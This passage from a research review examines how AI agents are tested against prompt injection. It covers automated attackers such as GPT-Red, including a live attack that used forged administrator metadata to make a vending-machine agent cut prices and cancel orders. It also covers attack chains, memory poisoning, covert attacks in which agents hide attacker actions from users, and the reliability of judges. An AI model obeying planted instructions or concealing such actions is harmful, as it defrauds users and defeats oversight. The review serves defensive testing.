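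Within these limits, automated attackers performed well when Wallace and colleagues tested them on scenarios from the public competition on indirect injection described earlier, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 matched the human contestants' average success rate when it had to write each attack without trying it first, and did better when it could test and revise. GPT-Red did better still. The competition fixed the goals and entry points, so this compared only skill in writing payloads. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

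They also tried GPT-Red on a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and took messages from customers over Slack. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then achieved all three of its goals on the live agent: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The attack used false metadata to make a message appear to come from an administrator. The experiment is good evidence that practising on a simulation can prepare an attack for a live agent, if the simulation is close enough.

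Another test suggests that the special training matters mainly on harder tasks. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks, using the same software. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on harder ones that GPT-Red solved. A team that cannot train its own attacker can therefore find the easier weaknesses with a general model and good software, but it should be cautious about concluding that an agent is secure when such a model stalls.

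### Do attacks carry over from one model to another?

Evidence from June and July 2026 suggests that attacks don't transfer well between models. A team that tests its agent only with downloaded payloads that worked elsewhere would probably miss many vulnerabilities, so most teams would probably need to develop their own attacks.

The ETH Zurich researchers tested GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models. Attacks written for one task succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B. For attacks meant to work across tasks, the rate fell from 47.5% to 36.0%. Both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest success rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

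These figures apply only to GCG, which surrounds the attacker's request with strings of apparently meaningless tokens. These strings depend on the details of one model's training. The researchers did not run the same test with the readable payloads that TAP produces, so their experiment does not establish the common claim that automated attacks do not transfer to leading models. They do cite a similar result for human-written attacks from the public competition, where 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model failed on all the closed models.

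Wallace and colleagues took readable attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found against each of nine models and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, partly because the training encouraged GPT-Red to look for each model's particular weaknesses. But one general strategy, text that imitates the target's own reasoning, worked reliably against a wide range of models. Guy similarly found that the exact payloads for Sonnet 4.5 failed on its successor, but the workflow could produce new ones by using them as examples.

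Strategies therefore seem to transfer better than exact wording. A downloaded set of payloads is a useful starting point, but if an agent resists all of them, the team has learned only that those versions failed. To learn more, the team has to revise them against its own agent, and again after each change of model, which requires queries, logs and a copy of the agent. In a chain, each planted text also has to suit the tools and data around it, a difficulty that none of these experiments measured.

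### Is cheap automation closing the gap?

There are good reasons to think the shortage of skills will soon matter much less. Guy, who was not a specialist in prompt injection, built a working system around a commercial coding agent. GPT-5.5 matched human contestants at writing attacks without special training. Microsoft offers a version of its red-teaming product that requires no programming. The SANS Institute's *SEC536* cites a 2026 survey in which 61% of practitioners used AI in red-team work, up from a minority a year earlier. The figure measures the use of AI as a testing tool rather than experience with testing AI systems, but people who already work this way should find it easier to automate attacks on agents.

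Other surveys suggest less enthusiasm. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the share of organisations in Cobalt's surveys that relied entirely on AI automation for testing fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and 78% of respondents said fully automated scanners had missed critical vulnerabilities. Cobalt sells tests by human experts, so it has a commercial interest in this result. In *AI pentesting in 2026*, practitioners named a poor understanding of how a business works as the most common weakness of AI tools, followed by complex attack chaining and creativity. Both surveys mostly concern AI tools that look for flaws in ordinary software, but building a chain of planted texts also requires knowing how people in a company work, such as who sends invitations and which documents an employee would trust.

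The stronger objection is that automation has mainly made it easier to write and retry payloads. In Guy's project and in GPT-Red's training, people had already built the environment, arranged for the agent to read the planted text and decided what would count as success. A model can help with some of this, as the Designer did for Liu and colleagues, but the Designer relied on complete records and fresh copies of the environment that the researchers provided.

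The gap is therefore likely to close faster for companies that build their own agents than for those that buy them. A company that builds its own agent controls the code and can add logs and create test accounts, and a coding agent may supply much of the missing skill within days. A company that buys a finished assistant may be unable to see the assistant's tool calls or reset its memory, and may not be allowed to attack the supplier's service. A better attacking model will not change that. The buyer needs to negotiate for a test account, step-by-step logs and written permission to plant content, preferably before it signs the contract.

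## Why is it hard to tell whether a chain test passed or failed?

A chain test that ends without harm does not prove that the agent resisted the attack. The agent may never have read the planted text, or the attack might have worked on another try. An attack can also appear to succeed when it didn't, because the agent would have taken the same action anyway or because a language model grading the run mistook an intention for a completed action. Testers can deal with each of these problems, but they need more records and more runs than they would for a simple pass-or-fail test.

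### Did the agent read the planted text?

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, May 2026) measured how often an attack fails because the agent never reaches the payload. ReAct is a common form of the agent loop in which the model reasons before each tool call. The study consisted of 460 runs on 20 simulated office tasks, such as checking a calendar or summarising a report, each with a planned sequence of three tool calls. Rashidi added a single payload to the result of one call and varied its position from the first call to the fifth. An attack succeeded if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a call that takes action, such as sending mail.

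Against GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate was 60% when the payload was in the first tool result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and zero in the fourth and fifth. In 13 of the 20 runs with the payload in the second result, the agent finished before making a second call, so the drop doesn't show that it became more resistant as it worked. When asked about the week's meetings, for example, it answered from the calendar and never looked up the contact record that contained the payload.

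| Position of the payload | Attack succeeded | Reached but not followed | Not reached | Success in all runs | Success where reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 67% (12 of 18) |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% | 57% (4 of 7) |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 | 10% | 29% (2 of 7) |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0% | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0% | 0 of 1 |

The overall success rate is the product of two probabilities:

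P(success) = P(reached) × P(success | reached)

For the second position, this is 0.35 × 0.57 = 20%. If the agent had followed the payload there as readily as in the first position, the overall rate would still have fallen to about 23% (0.35 × 0.67). Nearly all of the drop between the first two positions therefore comes from runs that ended early.

Among the runs that reached the payload, success also declined, from 12 of 18 to 2 of 7. Rashidi suggests that an agent that has already read harmless results understands its task better and is harder to divert. Wen and colleagues saw a similar decline in the timing experiment described earlier, so this explanation may be right, but seven runs are too few to establish it. If position made no difference, a gap at least as unlikely as this one would occur about 18% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The tasks that lasted long enough to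 reach a later payload also differed from the rest. On the four tasks that involved reading files, the attack succeeded twice in the first position, three times in the second and once in the third.

This weakens Rashidi's advice to clean at least the first tool result. The advice is based on the finding that 67% of the successes (12 of 18) occurred there, but that figure depends on how many of the 20 tasks ended after one call. Rashidi acknowledges that an attacker who knew that an agent had to open a file could put the payload in that file.

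The study has other limits. It tested two small, older models on simulated tools. No task needed a fourth or fifth call, so only five runs reached a payload in those positions, and the zeros there are mostly missing data. Rashidi also limited the agent to three, five or seven turns (roughly, tool calls) and concluded in the abstract that the limit made no difference. The results table supports this, with success rates of 60%, 60% and 65% for a payload in the first position. But in a figure summarising the design, Rashidi gives 10% for the three-turn limit and describes it as blocking the attack. The finding is uncertain until Rashidi corrects the table or the figure. Even if it is right, it would not carry over to AgentLAB, where the turn budget limits the attacker's moves.

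The other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, never carried out the attack. But when the payload was in the first tool result, Haiku answered 9 of the 20 requests without calling any tool, so the payload never reached it in those runs. The result is therefore better described as 0 of 11 than 0 of 20. The 9 runs included all four requests that involved deleting data, so the test provides no evidence about how Haiku would treat a payload during a deletion task. Rashidi predicts that the attack's success rate against Haiku would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if Haiku had to use tools every time, but the 11 runs in which it did use them don't support that.

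Testers should confirm from the log that the payload entered the model's context. Rashidi inferred this from the number of tool calls, which assumes that the agent uses its tools in the planned order, but in one successful attack the agent called the third tool early. A programming error also kept the payload out of the tool result in five combinations of task and position. In a table that recorded only success and failure, the agent would have seemed to resist the attack in those runs.

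In a chain, the tester has to check whether the agent read each planted text. Suppose a team runs the budget-review attack 20 times. The agent reads the planted invitation every time, searches for the email in eight runs, finds it in five and sends the message in three. The chain's success rate is 15%, but the agent obeyed the final request in three of the five runs in which it read the email. An attacker who found a better way to get the email in front of the agent could succeed much more than 15% of the time.

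### Did the planted text cause the action?

An agent can do what an attacker wants without being influenced by the attack. If the user has asked it to email the attendees of a meeting, an outgoing email is not evidence of an attack. To check for this, Rashidi ran all 20 tasks without a payload and found that the attacker's target never appeared in an action.

An early version of Rashidi's scoring program produced five false successes. It counted a run as a success if the target appeared anywhere in the record and the agent called an action tool for any reason. Because the payload contained the target, an agent that read the payload, ignored it and sent the email the user had asked for would be scored as compromised. Rashidi corrected this before analysing the results.

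*CoDeL*, a September 2026 method for training agents to resist injections, uses a more careful comparison. A language model judge receives records of the attacked run and a clean run of the same task, along with the step at which the payload became visible. It ignores everything the agent did up to that step and decides whether the agent then carried out the planted instruction. The agent's comments do not count, so an agent that complains about an injection but obeys it has failed.

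If the attack succeeded, the judge names the first action that only the injection can explain. An action that also appears in the clean run cannot be that action. The number of steps from the payload to this action is the attack's latency:

Λ = t_dev − t_inj

where t_inj is the step at which the payload becomes visible and t_dev is the step at which the agent first deviates to serve the attacker. (CoDeL calls these steps "turns".)

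In one example, a banking agent reads a landlord's notice about a rent increase, to which the attacker has added a false correction requesting a separate €50 payment. The agent reads the notice at step 1, raises the standing order to the new rent at step 2 and pays the attacker at step 3, so the latency is 2. Without the clean run, a judge might suspect the change to the standing order, because it also moves money in response to a document. The clean run shows that the agent would have made that change without the attack.

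The CoDeL paper compares the judge with three human experts on 80 samples from each of three datasets. The judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict on success or failure 90% to 93.75% of the time. The paper also reports "100%" consistency for the step the judge names, but this means only that every named step passed a feasibility check. It does not report whether the experts would have chosen the same step, so the latency figures are less certain than the verdicts.

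One clean run is also an unreliable baseline, because an agent's behaviour can vary between runs even when nobody attacks it. On one of Rashidi's tasks, GPT-4o-mini called no tools in one run and made three calls in another, although Rashidi used the setting that minimises randomness and changed only the turn limit. An action missing from one clean run might therefore appear in the next. Recording several clean runs of each task can reduce this risk. Testers also need several clean runs to detect attacks like the one on the thrifty shopping agent, where every run ends in a purchase and the damage is a shift in the price.

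Comparing an attack run with a clean run can show that planted text changed what the agent did, but not that the attack worked as a chain. An attack works as a chain only if its later tool calls depend on the earlier ones. Yao and colleagues require evidence that each attack used its intended route. They build their tool-chaining attacks from "causal tool handoffs" between one tool and the next, and run them only in environments whose tools can form such a sequence.

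A tester can check whether the attack depends on each planted text by removing one text at a time and running the attack again. If the agent in the budget-review example still sends the message without the invitation, the email is a single payload rather than part of a chain. The log can provide further evidence of dependence if a later call uses an address or file name that the agent could have obtained only from an earlier call.

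### How many runs are enough?

A run of failures is weak evidence of safety when the number of runs is small. Suppose an attack has the same chance p of success in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate still compatible with those failures at 95% confidence is the one that would produce them 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

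For 20 runs, p is about 14%. An attack that works one time in seven or eight could therefore easily go unnoticed. (Rashidi gives 16.1% for the same result, using a two-sided method called the Wilson interval.)

| Runs without a success | Highest success rate compatible with this |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Dividing three by the number of runs is a shortcut that gives nearly the same answers for 60 runs or more. Only runs that reached the payload count towards a claim about resistance. Haiku's 11 such runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 24%. A team trying to show that its agent follows a payload less than 1% of the time needs about 300 runs in which the agent reads it, or about 900 runs in total if only a third get that far.

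These runs can be cheap. Rashidi's 460 runs took about 25 minutes and cost $0.36 in total. Runs on a real service can be slow. Guy needed two to three minutes for each run by hand, and at that rate 300 runs would take 10 to 15 hours.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated runs of one task usually are not. A team that runs 20 tasks 15 times each has 300 runs, but it may have missed the kind of task on which its agent is weak. Repeating a task shows how much its results vary by chance, but the team can learn about other kinds of tasks only by testing a wider range.

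*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows how much the result can depend on how researchers count repeated runs. The researchers ran the payload from each search six times. Against GPT-5, the payloads meant to work across tasks succeeded in only 4.7% of runs, but they worked at least once on 30% of the 80 combinations of user task and attack goal within four attempts. An attempt must include several runs, because four single runs at 4.7% could succeed on at most 18.8% of the combinations.

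Payloads written for one task succeeded almost as often per run (4.5%) but worked at least once on only about 14% of the combinations, so they were more reliable on fewer tasks. A team that ran each combination once could not have told whether payloads worked reliably on a few tasks or occasionally on many.

Teams need more runs still to compare two versions of an attack or a defence. Rashidi tested different styles of payload in the first tool result. An authoritative tone succeeded in 12 of 20 runs and plain wording in 5 of 20. Even this gap of 35 percentage points narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Rashidi calculates that 28 runs of each style would have given an 80% chance of detecting it. By the same formula, a team whose new guardrail cuts an attack's success rate from 20% to 10% would need about 200 runs with the guardrail and 200 without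 it to have the same chance of detecting the drop.

### Can a language model judge the result?

The most reliable way to tell whether an attack worked is to inspect the environment afterwards. AgentDojo does this with code that checks, for example, whether the agent sent an email or transferred money. If the agent says it will send an email but doesn't, the attack doesn't count as successful.

Some harms leave no such evidence to inspect. One of AgentDojo's attack goals is to make a travel agent recommend a particular hotel, which changes only the reply. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the harm is a complete written procedure for making a dangerous substance, so the researchers use a language model to check the agent's final answer. They use this model only after the run has ended, so it plays no part in the attack.

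Language-model judges can be badly wrong about whether an agent completed an action. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with AgentDojo's checks. The judge labeled every successful attack correctly but also labeled many failed attacks as successful. Only 52.3% of the attacks it labeled successful against Qwen3-4B had worked, and 29.4% of those against GPT-5.

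The judge's overall accuracy was higher on GPT-5 (85.9%) than on Qwen3-4B (53.1%), mainly because most attacks on GPT-5 failed and the judge usually labelled the failures correctly. But together, the reported figures imply that it labelled about 20% of attacks on GPT-5 as successful when about 6% had worked, and nearly all attacks on Qwen3-4B as successful when about half had worked. A team that used these verdicts as its final result would have overstated the success rate on GPT-5 more than threefold.

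The study's own success rates do not have this problem because they come from AgentDojo's checks. The researchers used the judge to guide their search for better payloads. It scored the agent's first response after the injection and gave high marks for partial progress or a stated intention to comply. These scores help an attacker choose which draft to improve, but they are a poor test of a chain because the harmful call may come several steps later and the agent may stop before reaching it.

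CoDeL's judge reads the whole run and did much better, but its accuracy was measured on a sample with equal numbers of successes and failures. On its weakest dataset, it recognised 36 of 40 successes and 36 of 40 failures. If attacks really succeeded 5% of the time, a judge with those error rates would report success in 14% of runs (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), and only about a third of those reports would be correct. That share falls further as the agent gets better at resisting attacks.

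Testers should therefore check the environment wherever they can and have a person review any success reported only by a language model, which takes little time when successes are rare. Reviewing a sample of reported failures is also worthwhile, because a judge with these error rates would miss one success in ten.

### Successes the user never notices

A tester who reads only the agent's reply will miss many successful attacks. In August 2026, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often an agent carries out a planted instruction without mentioning it. (They are a different team from the one behind *Divide and Inject*.) They divide the attack success rate into a covert part, where the final reply contains no sign of the attacker's task, and an overt part, where the user could notice it:

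attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

The researchers tested single payloads on all 949 pairs of user task and attack goal in AgentDojo, using agents based on four models. On Llama-3.3-70B, two attacks were about equally effective by the usual measure, success rate, but differed widely in how often they were covert. ChatInject, which imitates the markers that separate speakers in the model's input, succeeded in 32.14% of cases but was covert in only 2.63% of all cases. The researchers' own attack, ICoA, succeeded in 32.46% and was covert in 23.81%. Someone reading only the agents' replies could have caught most of ChatInject's successes but would have missed nearly three-quarters of ICoA's.

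Whether a successful attack is overt or covert seems to depend largely on what the agent does last. Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful runs of existing attacks. In 70.92% of the overt successes, the agent replied immediately after completing the attacker's task, and the reply tended to describe what it had just done. In 67.70% of the covert ones, the agent returned to the user's task before replying. ICoA exploits this by directing the agent to resume the user's request after completing the attacker's.

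An experiment supports that explanation. The researchers added to ChatInject the part of ICoA that sends the agent back to the user's task. On Llama-3.3-70B, ChatInject's covert success rate rose from 2.63% to 26.34%, while its total success rate rose only from 32.14% to 37.51%. Most of the increase in covert successes therefore came from attacks that had previously succeeded visibly. The pattern also appeared on another benchmark, InjecAgent, where ChatInject succeeded in 250 of 544 cases, none of them covert, and ICoA succeeded in 213, of which 161 were covert.

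The split relies on another language-model judge, GPT-4o, which reads the final reply and decides whether it reveals the attack. AgentDojo's checks had already established whether the attack worked, so this judge had a narrower task than the one in the June study. In a sample of 500 successful attacks, GPT-4o classified 198 as covert and human reviewers classified 201. The similar totals are reassuring, but errors in opposite directions would cancel out, and the researchers do not report how often GPT-4o and the reviewers agreed on individual runs.

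A covert success can still arouse suspicion. The study considered only the final reply, but some products also show each tool call or ask for approval. The user may also notice that the agent did the job badly. Under ICoA, the agent based on Qwen3-235B completed 35.09% of user tasks correctly, compared with 89.69% without an attack.

Lee and colleagues did not test chains, but their explanation suggests that some would be easier to notice than others. In AgentLAB's task injection, the attacker's action comes at the end of the sequence, where an agent is more likely to report it. In the refund attack by Liu and colleagues, the false summary led to a second payment during work the user had asked for, so even a reply that mentioned the payment might not have seemed strange. To check whether a chain would be noticed, a tester can use the environment to record whether the attack worked and, separately,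 use the reply to record whether the user could have known.

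## Do chains succeed more often than single payloads?

Chains succeeded more often than single payloads in the most direct comparison so far, but the gain varied widely between models. In AgentLAB, Jiang and colleagues tested both attacks on agents based on six models. Chains did clearly better on four models and about the same on a fifth, and neither attack ever worked on the sixth. However, the attacker could revise the chains and had up to five tries, while the single payload was a fixed text with one try. The results therefore show how much better a persistent attacker does than a crude one, but not how much of the gain comes from dividing the attack.

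### How AgentLAB tests an agent

AgentLAB came out in February 2026 with 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. Jiang and colleagues took the more complex environments from existing benchmarks, including AgentDojo and the simulated shop WebShop, and added a sample of simpler ones. In each case, the attacker wants the agent to carry out a malicious task. In the attacks that use planted text, the agent also has an ordinary task from its user.

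Language models run the attacks. A planner analyzes the malicious task and chooses a strategy. An attacker writes the messages or planted texts and revises them if the agent doesn't comply. A judge then decides whether the attack has reached its goal. The planner and judge were GPT-5.1. The attacker was usually a version of Qwen-3 with its safety training removed, but GPT-5.1 wrote the planted texts for task injection and memory poisoning.

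The attacker could take up to 7 turns in intent hijacking and 20 in tool chaining, the two attack types in which the user is malicious. In the three types that rely on planted text, the limits were 15 turns for objective drifting, 5 for task injection and 12 for memory poisoning. Because the limits differ, a higher success rate for one type does not prove that it is the stronger attack.

### The direct comparison

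Jiang and colleagues compared chains with single payloads only for task injection, where the chain leads to the attacker's task through intermediate steps such as a search. The single payload, taken from AgentDojo, is a message telling the agent to put the attacker's task first. The agents had no added defences.

| Model | Single payload | Chain | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
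| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 36.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 19.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

All these percentages are consistent with a set of 144 test cases. If so, the chain succeeded in 62 cases on Gemini 3 Flash and the single payload in 59, a gap that could easily be chance. The larger gaps on Qwen-3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.1 are unlikely to be chance. The 0% success rates on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are good evidence that it resists these particular attacks, but a true success rate of about 2% could still produce 144 failures in a row.

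The GPT-5.1 result is the most worrying for defenders. A team that tested only the single payload would have seen about 3 successes in 144 cases and might have considered the agent nearly safe, but the chain succeeded about ten times as often. However, the gain in percentage points was close to that on GPT-4o, where the single payload already worked most of the time.

The way Jiang and colleagues checked their malicious tasks may exaggerate the tenfold increase. To make sure the tasks were malicious, they confirmed that GPT-5.1 consistently refused each one. The single payload states the task outright, so the single-payload tests on GPT-5.1 used requests that the same model had already refused. The single payload might have succeeded more often with a different set of tasks.

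The single-payload results predicted fairly well which models would resist the chain. If you rank the six models by each column of the table, only GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 change places. A team choosing between models could have learned a lot from the simpler single-payload test, but would have misjudged how often a chain would work, especially on GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1.

### More steps or more tries?

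The attacker that built the chains had the feedback and stored examples described earlier, in addition to the extra steps. According to the paper's appendix, it also had up to five rounds per case, writing new planted texts and running the agent on them in each round.

If the attacker could also use the single payload five times on each case, and each try were independent, the single payload's success rate would rise from p to 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

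| Model | Single payload, one try | Single payload, five independent tries | Chain, up to five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | over 99% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 99% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 97% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 93% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 10% | 21.5% |

An agent that ignores a message once will probably ignore it again, so real tries are not independent. The true rate for five tries with a fixed payload should therefore fall between the first two columns of percentages. On four models the chain's rate is also in that range, so extra tries alone might explain its advantage. On GPT-5.1 the chain beat even the optimistic figure for the single payload. Repeating the same text could not explain that result, though rewording it between tries might.

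To separate these effects, researchers would also have to test a single payload that the attacker can revise and a fixed chain. All four attacks would need the same tasks, and the two adaptive ones would need the same number of tries. AgentLAB tests only the fixed single payload and the adaptive chain. The STAC comparison described earlier had a similar problem.

Extra turns helped the attacker more than extra text optimisation on GPT-4o and Qwen-3. Task injection success on GPT-4o rose from 0% with no turns to about 80% with five, and on Qwen-3 it levelled off at about 90% after three. This is weak evidence that longer chains work better. With no turns there is no attack, so part of the steep rise comes from having any planted text at all. The slopes are also hard to compare because an extra turn and an extra round of optimisation take different amounts of effort. Finally, the limit of five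 turns for task injection matches the limit of five rounds in the appendix. If these are the same thing, an extra "turn" is another try at the whole chain rather than another link in it.

The experiment also left out GPT-5.1, the model on which a test with single payloads would have been most misleading. A fixed payload already worked more than half the time on GPT-4o and Qwen-3, so an attacker hardly needed a chain. AgentLAB doesn't show how much the extra steps matter on a model that resists blunt requests, which would be more useful to know.

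Chains may also do worse on some models, because an agent can finish its task before it reaches a later text in the chain, as happened in many of Rashidi's runs. The near tie on Gemini 3 Flash could mean that the chain persuaded the agent more often but lost that advantage when the agent failed to take an intermediate step. The published totals can't confirm this, because they don't show where the failed chains stopped.

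### Drifting and poisoned memory

AgentLAB has no single-payload version of the other attacks with planted text, so their success rates cannot be used to judge whether chains succeed more often than single payloads. The rates do show that resistance to one kind of chain does not guarantee resistance to another.

| Model | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning | Average of these three | Average of all five types |
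|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2% | 93.1% | 48.0% | 77.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 79.9% | 63.3% | 74.1% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.4% | 86.8% | 34.6% | 62.9% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 21.5% | 51.3% | 48.8% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 43.1% | 67.3% | 42.1% | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 0% | 38.8% | 14.7% | 28.9% |

The average for all five types includes the attacks by a malicious user, which raise it for every model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this average is almost twice the average for planted text. Jiang and colleagues report an overall rate of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but its five results average 60.2%. Their overall rates for the other models match the averages, so 69.9% is probably a misprint.

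GPT-5.1 rarely obeyed the blunt payload, but objective drifting succeeded 73.7% of the time. Drifting does not require the agent to accept a second task, so a model that has learned to ignore injected commands may still be vulnerable to it. However, some of the planted texts were direct commands, so the result does not show how often gentle persuasion alone would have succeeded.

Memory poisoning changed the models' ranking by attack success rate the most. Gemini 3 Flash had one of the lowest rates for objective drifting but the highest for memory poisoning. Memory poisoning also worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 38.8% of cases, although task injection never did. A likely reason is that the agent sees the false memory as its own user's preference rather than as text from a web page. If so, training a model to distrust what its tools return will not be enough to protect an agent with long-term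 memory.

The memory attacker could also revise its text over several rounds. The planner proposed up to three strategies for each case, the attacker turned them into supposed preferences of no more than 15 words, and a judge scored how innocent each one looked. The final versions therefore came from a search that a stranger sending one email could not easily run.

The memory results also lack a baseline. Jiang and colleagues chose requests that an agent would normally refuse, but they report no success rates for the same requests without the false memories. If Gemini 3 Flash would have carried out some of them anyway, its 67.3% success rate overstates the effect of the poisoning. A team repeating this test should run each request with a clean memory first.

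### When the user is the attacker

Other evidence on multi-turn attacks comes from conversations with a malicious user. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 closed models, which followed a similar Cisco study of eight open-weight models in 2025. Cisco sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies.

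| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

The multi-turn attacks worked much better than single prompts on some models, but worse on all three Amazon models. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models, even though a third of the single prompts had worked on it. A buyer who looked only at the single-prompt results would have ranked it well below GPT-5.4, but it resisted the multi-turn attacks better than GPT-5.4 did.

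These differences are not purely an effect of the number of turns, because Cisco used separate sets of attacks for the two tests rather than making the same requests in two ways. The single prompts may have included tricks to which the Amazon models were especially vulnerable.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared the same requests in both forms and found a much smaller average difference. Jailbreaks succeeded 21.0% of the time as single prompts and 24.1% of the time over several turns. Individual models showed larger differences. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns, and 8.3% worked only as a single prompt. On GPT-3.5, none of the successful attacks worked only over several turns, and a third worked only as a single prompt.

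Two similar success rates can therefore come from different sets of cases. This could also be true of Gemini 3 Flash in AgentLAB, where the chain and the single payload succeeded about equally often. If they succeeded on different tasks, a team that tested only one kind of attack would miss many of its agent's weaknesses. Testers can check for this by recording and comparing the results for each task, not just the totals.

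The size of the effect Cisco measured can't be assumed to hold for planted text. AgentLAB gives the clearest reason, because it tests both malicious users and planted text. When a malicious user chained harmless-looking requests, the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 73.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Task injection through planted text succeeded 21.5% of the time on GPT-5.1 and never on Claude. The tasks and turn limits differed, but the success rates for malicious users are clearly a poor estimate of those for planted text.

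A malicious user can reply to a refusal, while an attacker who plants text usually cannot. But that attacker may need only an ordinary email, whereas Cisco tested requests for things that models learn to refuse, such as hate speech.

Conley and Chang also tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. They warn that their attacks may under-represent failures that involve tools or develop over a long run, which are the failures that matter for chains.

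Security teams still need to test the interaction an attacker would use, with the settings the product will have. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88% to 43%. A team that tests an agent with one setting and deploys it with another could badly misjudge its resistance to attacks, whether they come from a user or a web page.

### How robust are current models?

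Newer models resist injection much better than those in AgentLAB, at least in their developers' tests. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack several of its models in scenarios from the public injection competition described earlier. Wallace and colleagues report that the success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% of attempts for GPT-5.6. When they replayed the human contestants' attacks, none worked on GPT-5.6.

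The same model, GPT-5.6, did worse on harder tests. For these, Wallace and colleagues kept some attacks, some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of its training. The excluded attacks included the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted between a little over half and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. The figure of under 4% may also make the model look more resistant than it is, because its training had included other attacks by GPT-Red. On the other hand, OpenAI ran the competition scenarios without the additional protections its products have.

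An outside test gave a less reassuring result. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, adds attacks based on the company's own threat research to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. PromptArmor ran every model at medium reasoning effort, while OpenAI used roughly high effort, and the attacks and tasks also differed. The success rate depends so heavily on the test that neither figure shows how robust the model is in general.

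The newest models did better on PromptArmor's benchmark. The attack success rate was 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are between 2 and 4 percentage points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 is probably real for the attacks tested, but this result can't be extended to other attacks.

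OpenAI's own figures for another recent model, GPT-6 Sol, are similar. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The indirect figure is the relevant one for planted text, and it means that about one attack in 35 succeeded.

Anthropic has also reported progress. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, was the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection, according to the system card that Anthropic published in September. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.)

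The details are harder to interpret. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites the card for Claude Fable 5 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5), which gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injections in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. The 0.41% is an excellent result if it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked. But if it is the share of individual attempts that worked, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time (1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰).

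*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the research institute Simula, is more critical. It concluded from the same card that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had played this down. Both assessments could be correct for different tests. Anthropic's summary puts Mythos 5 between two earlier models on the company's safety tests for coding and computer use, even though the model set a record on Gray Swan's benchmark.

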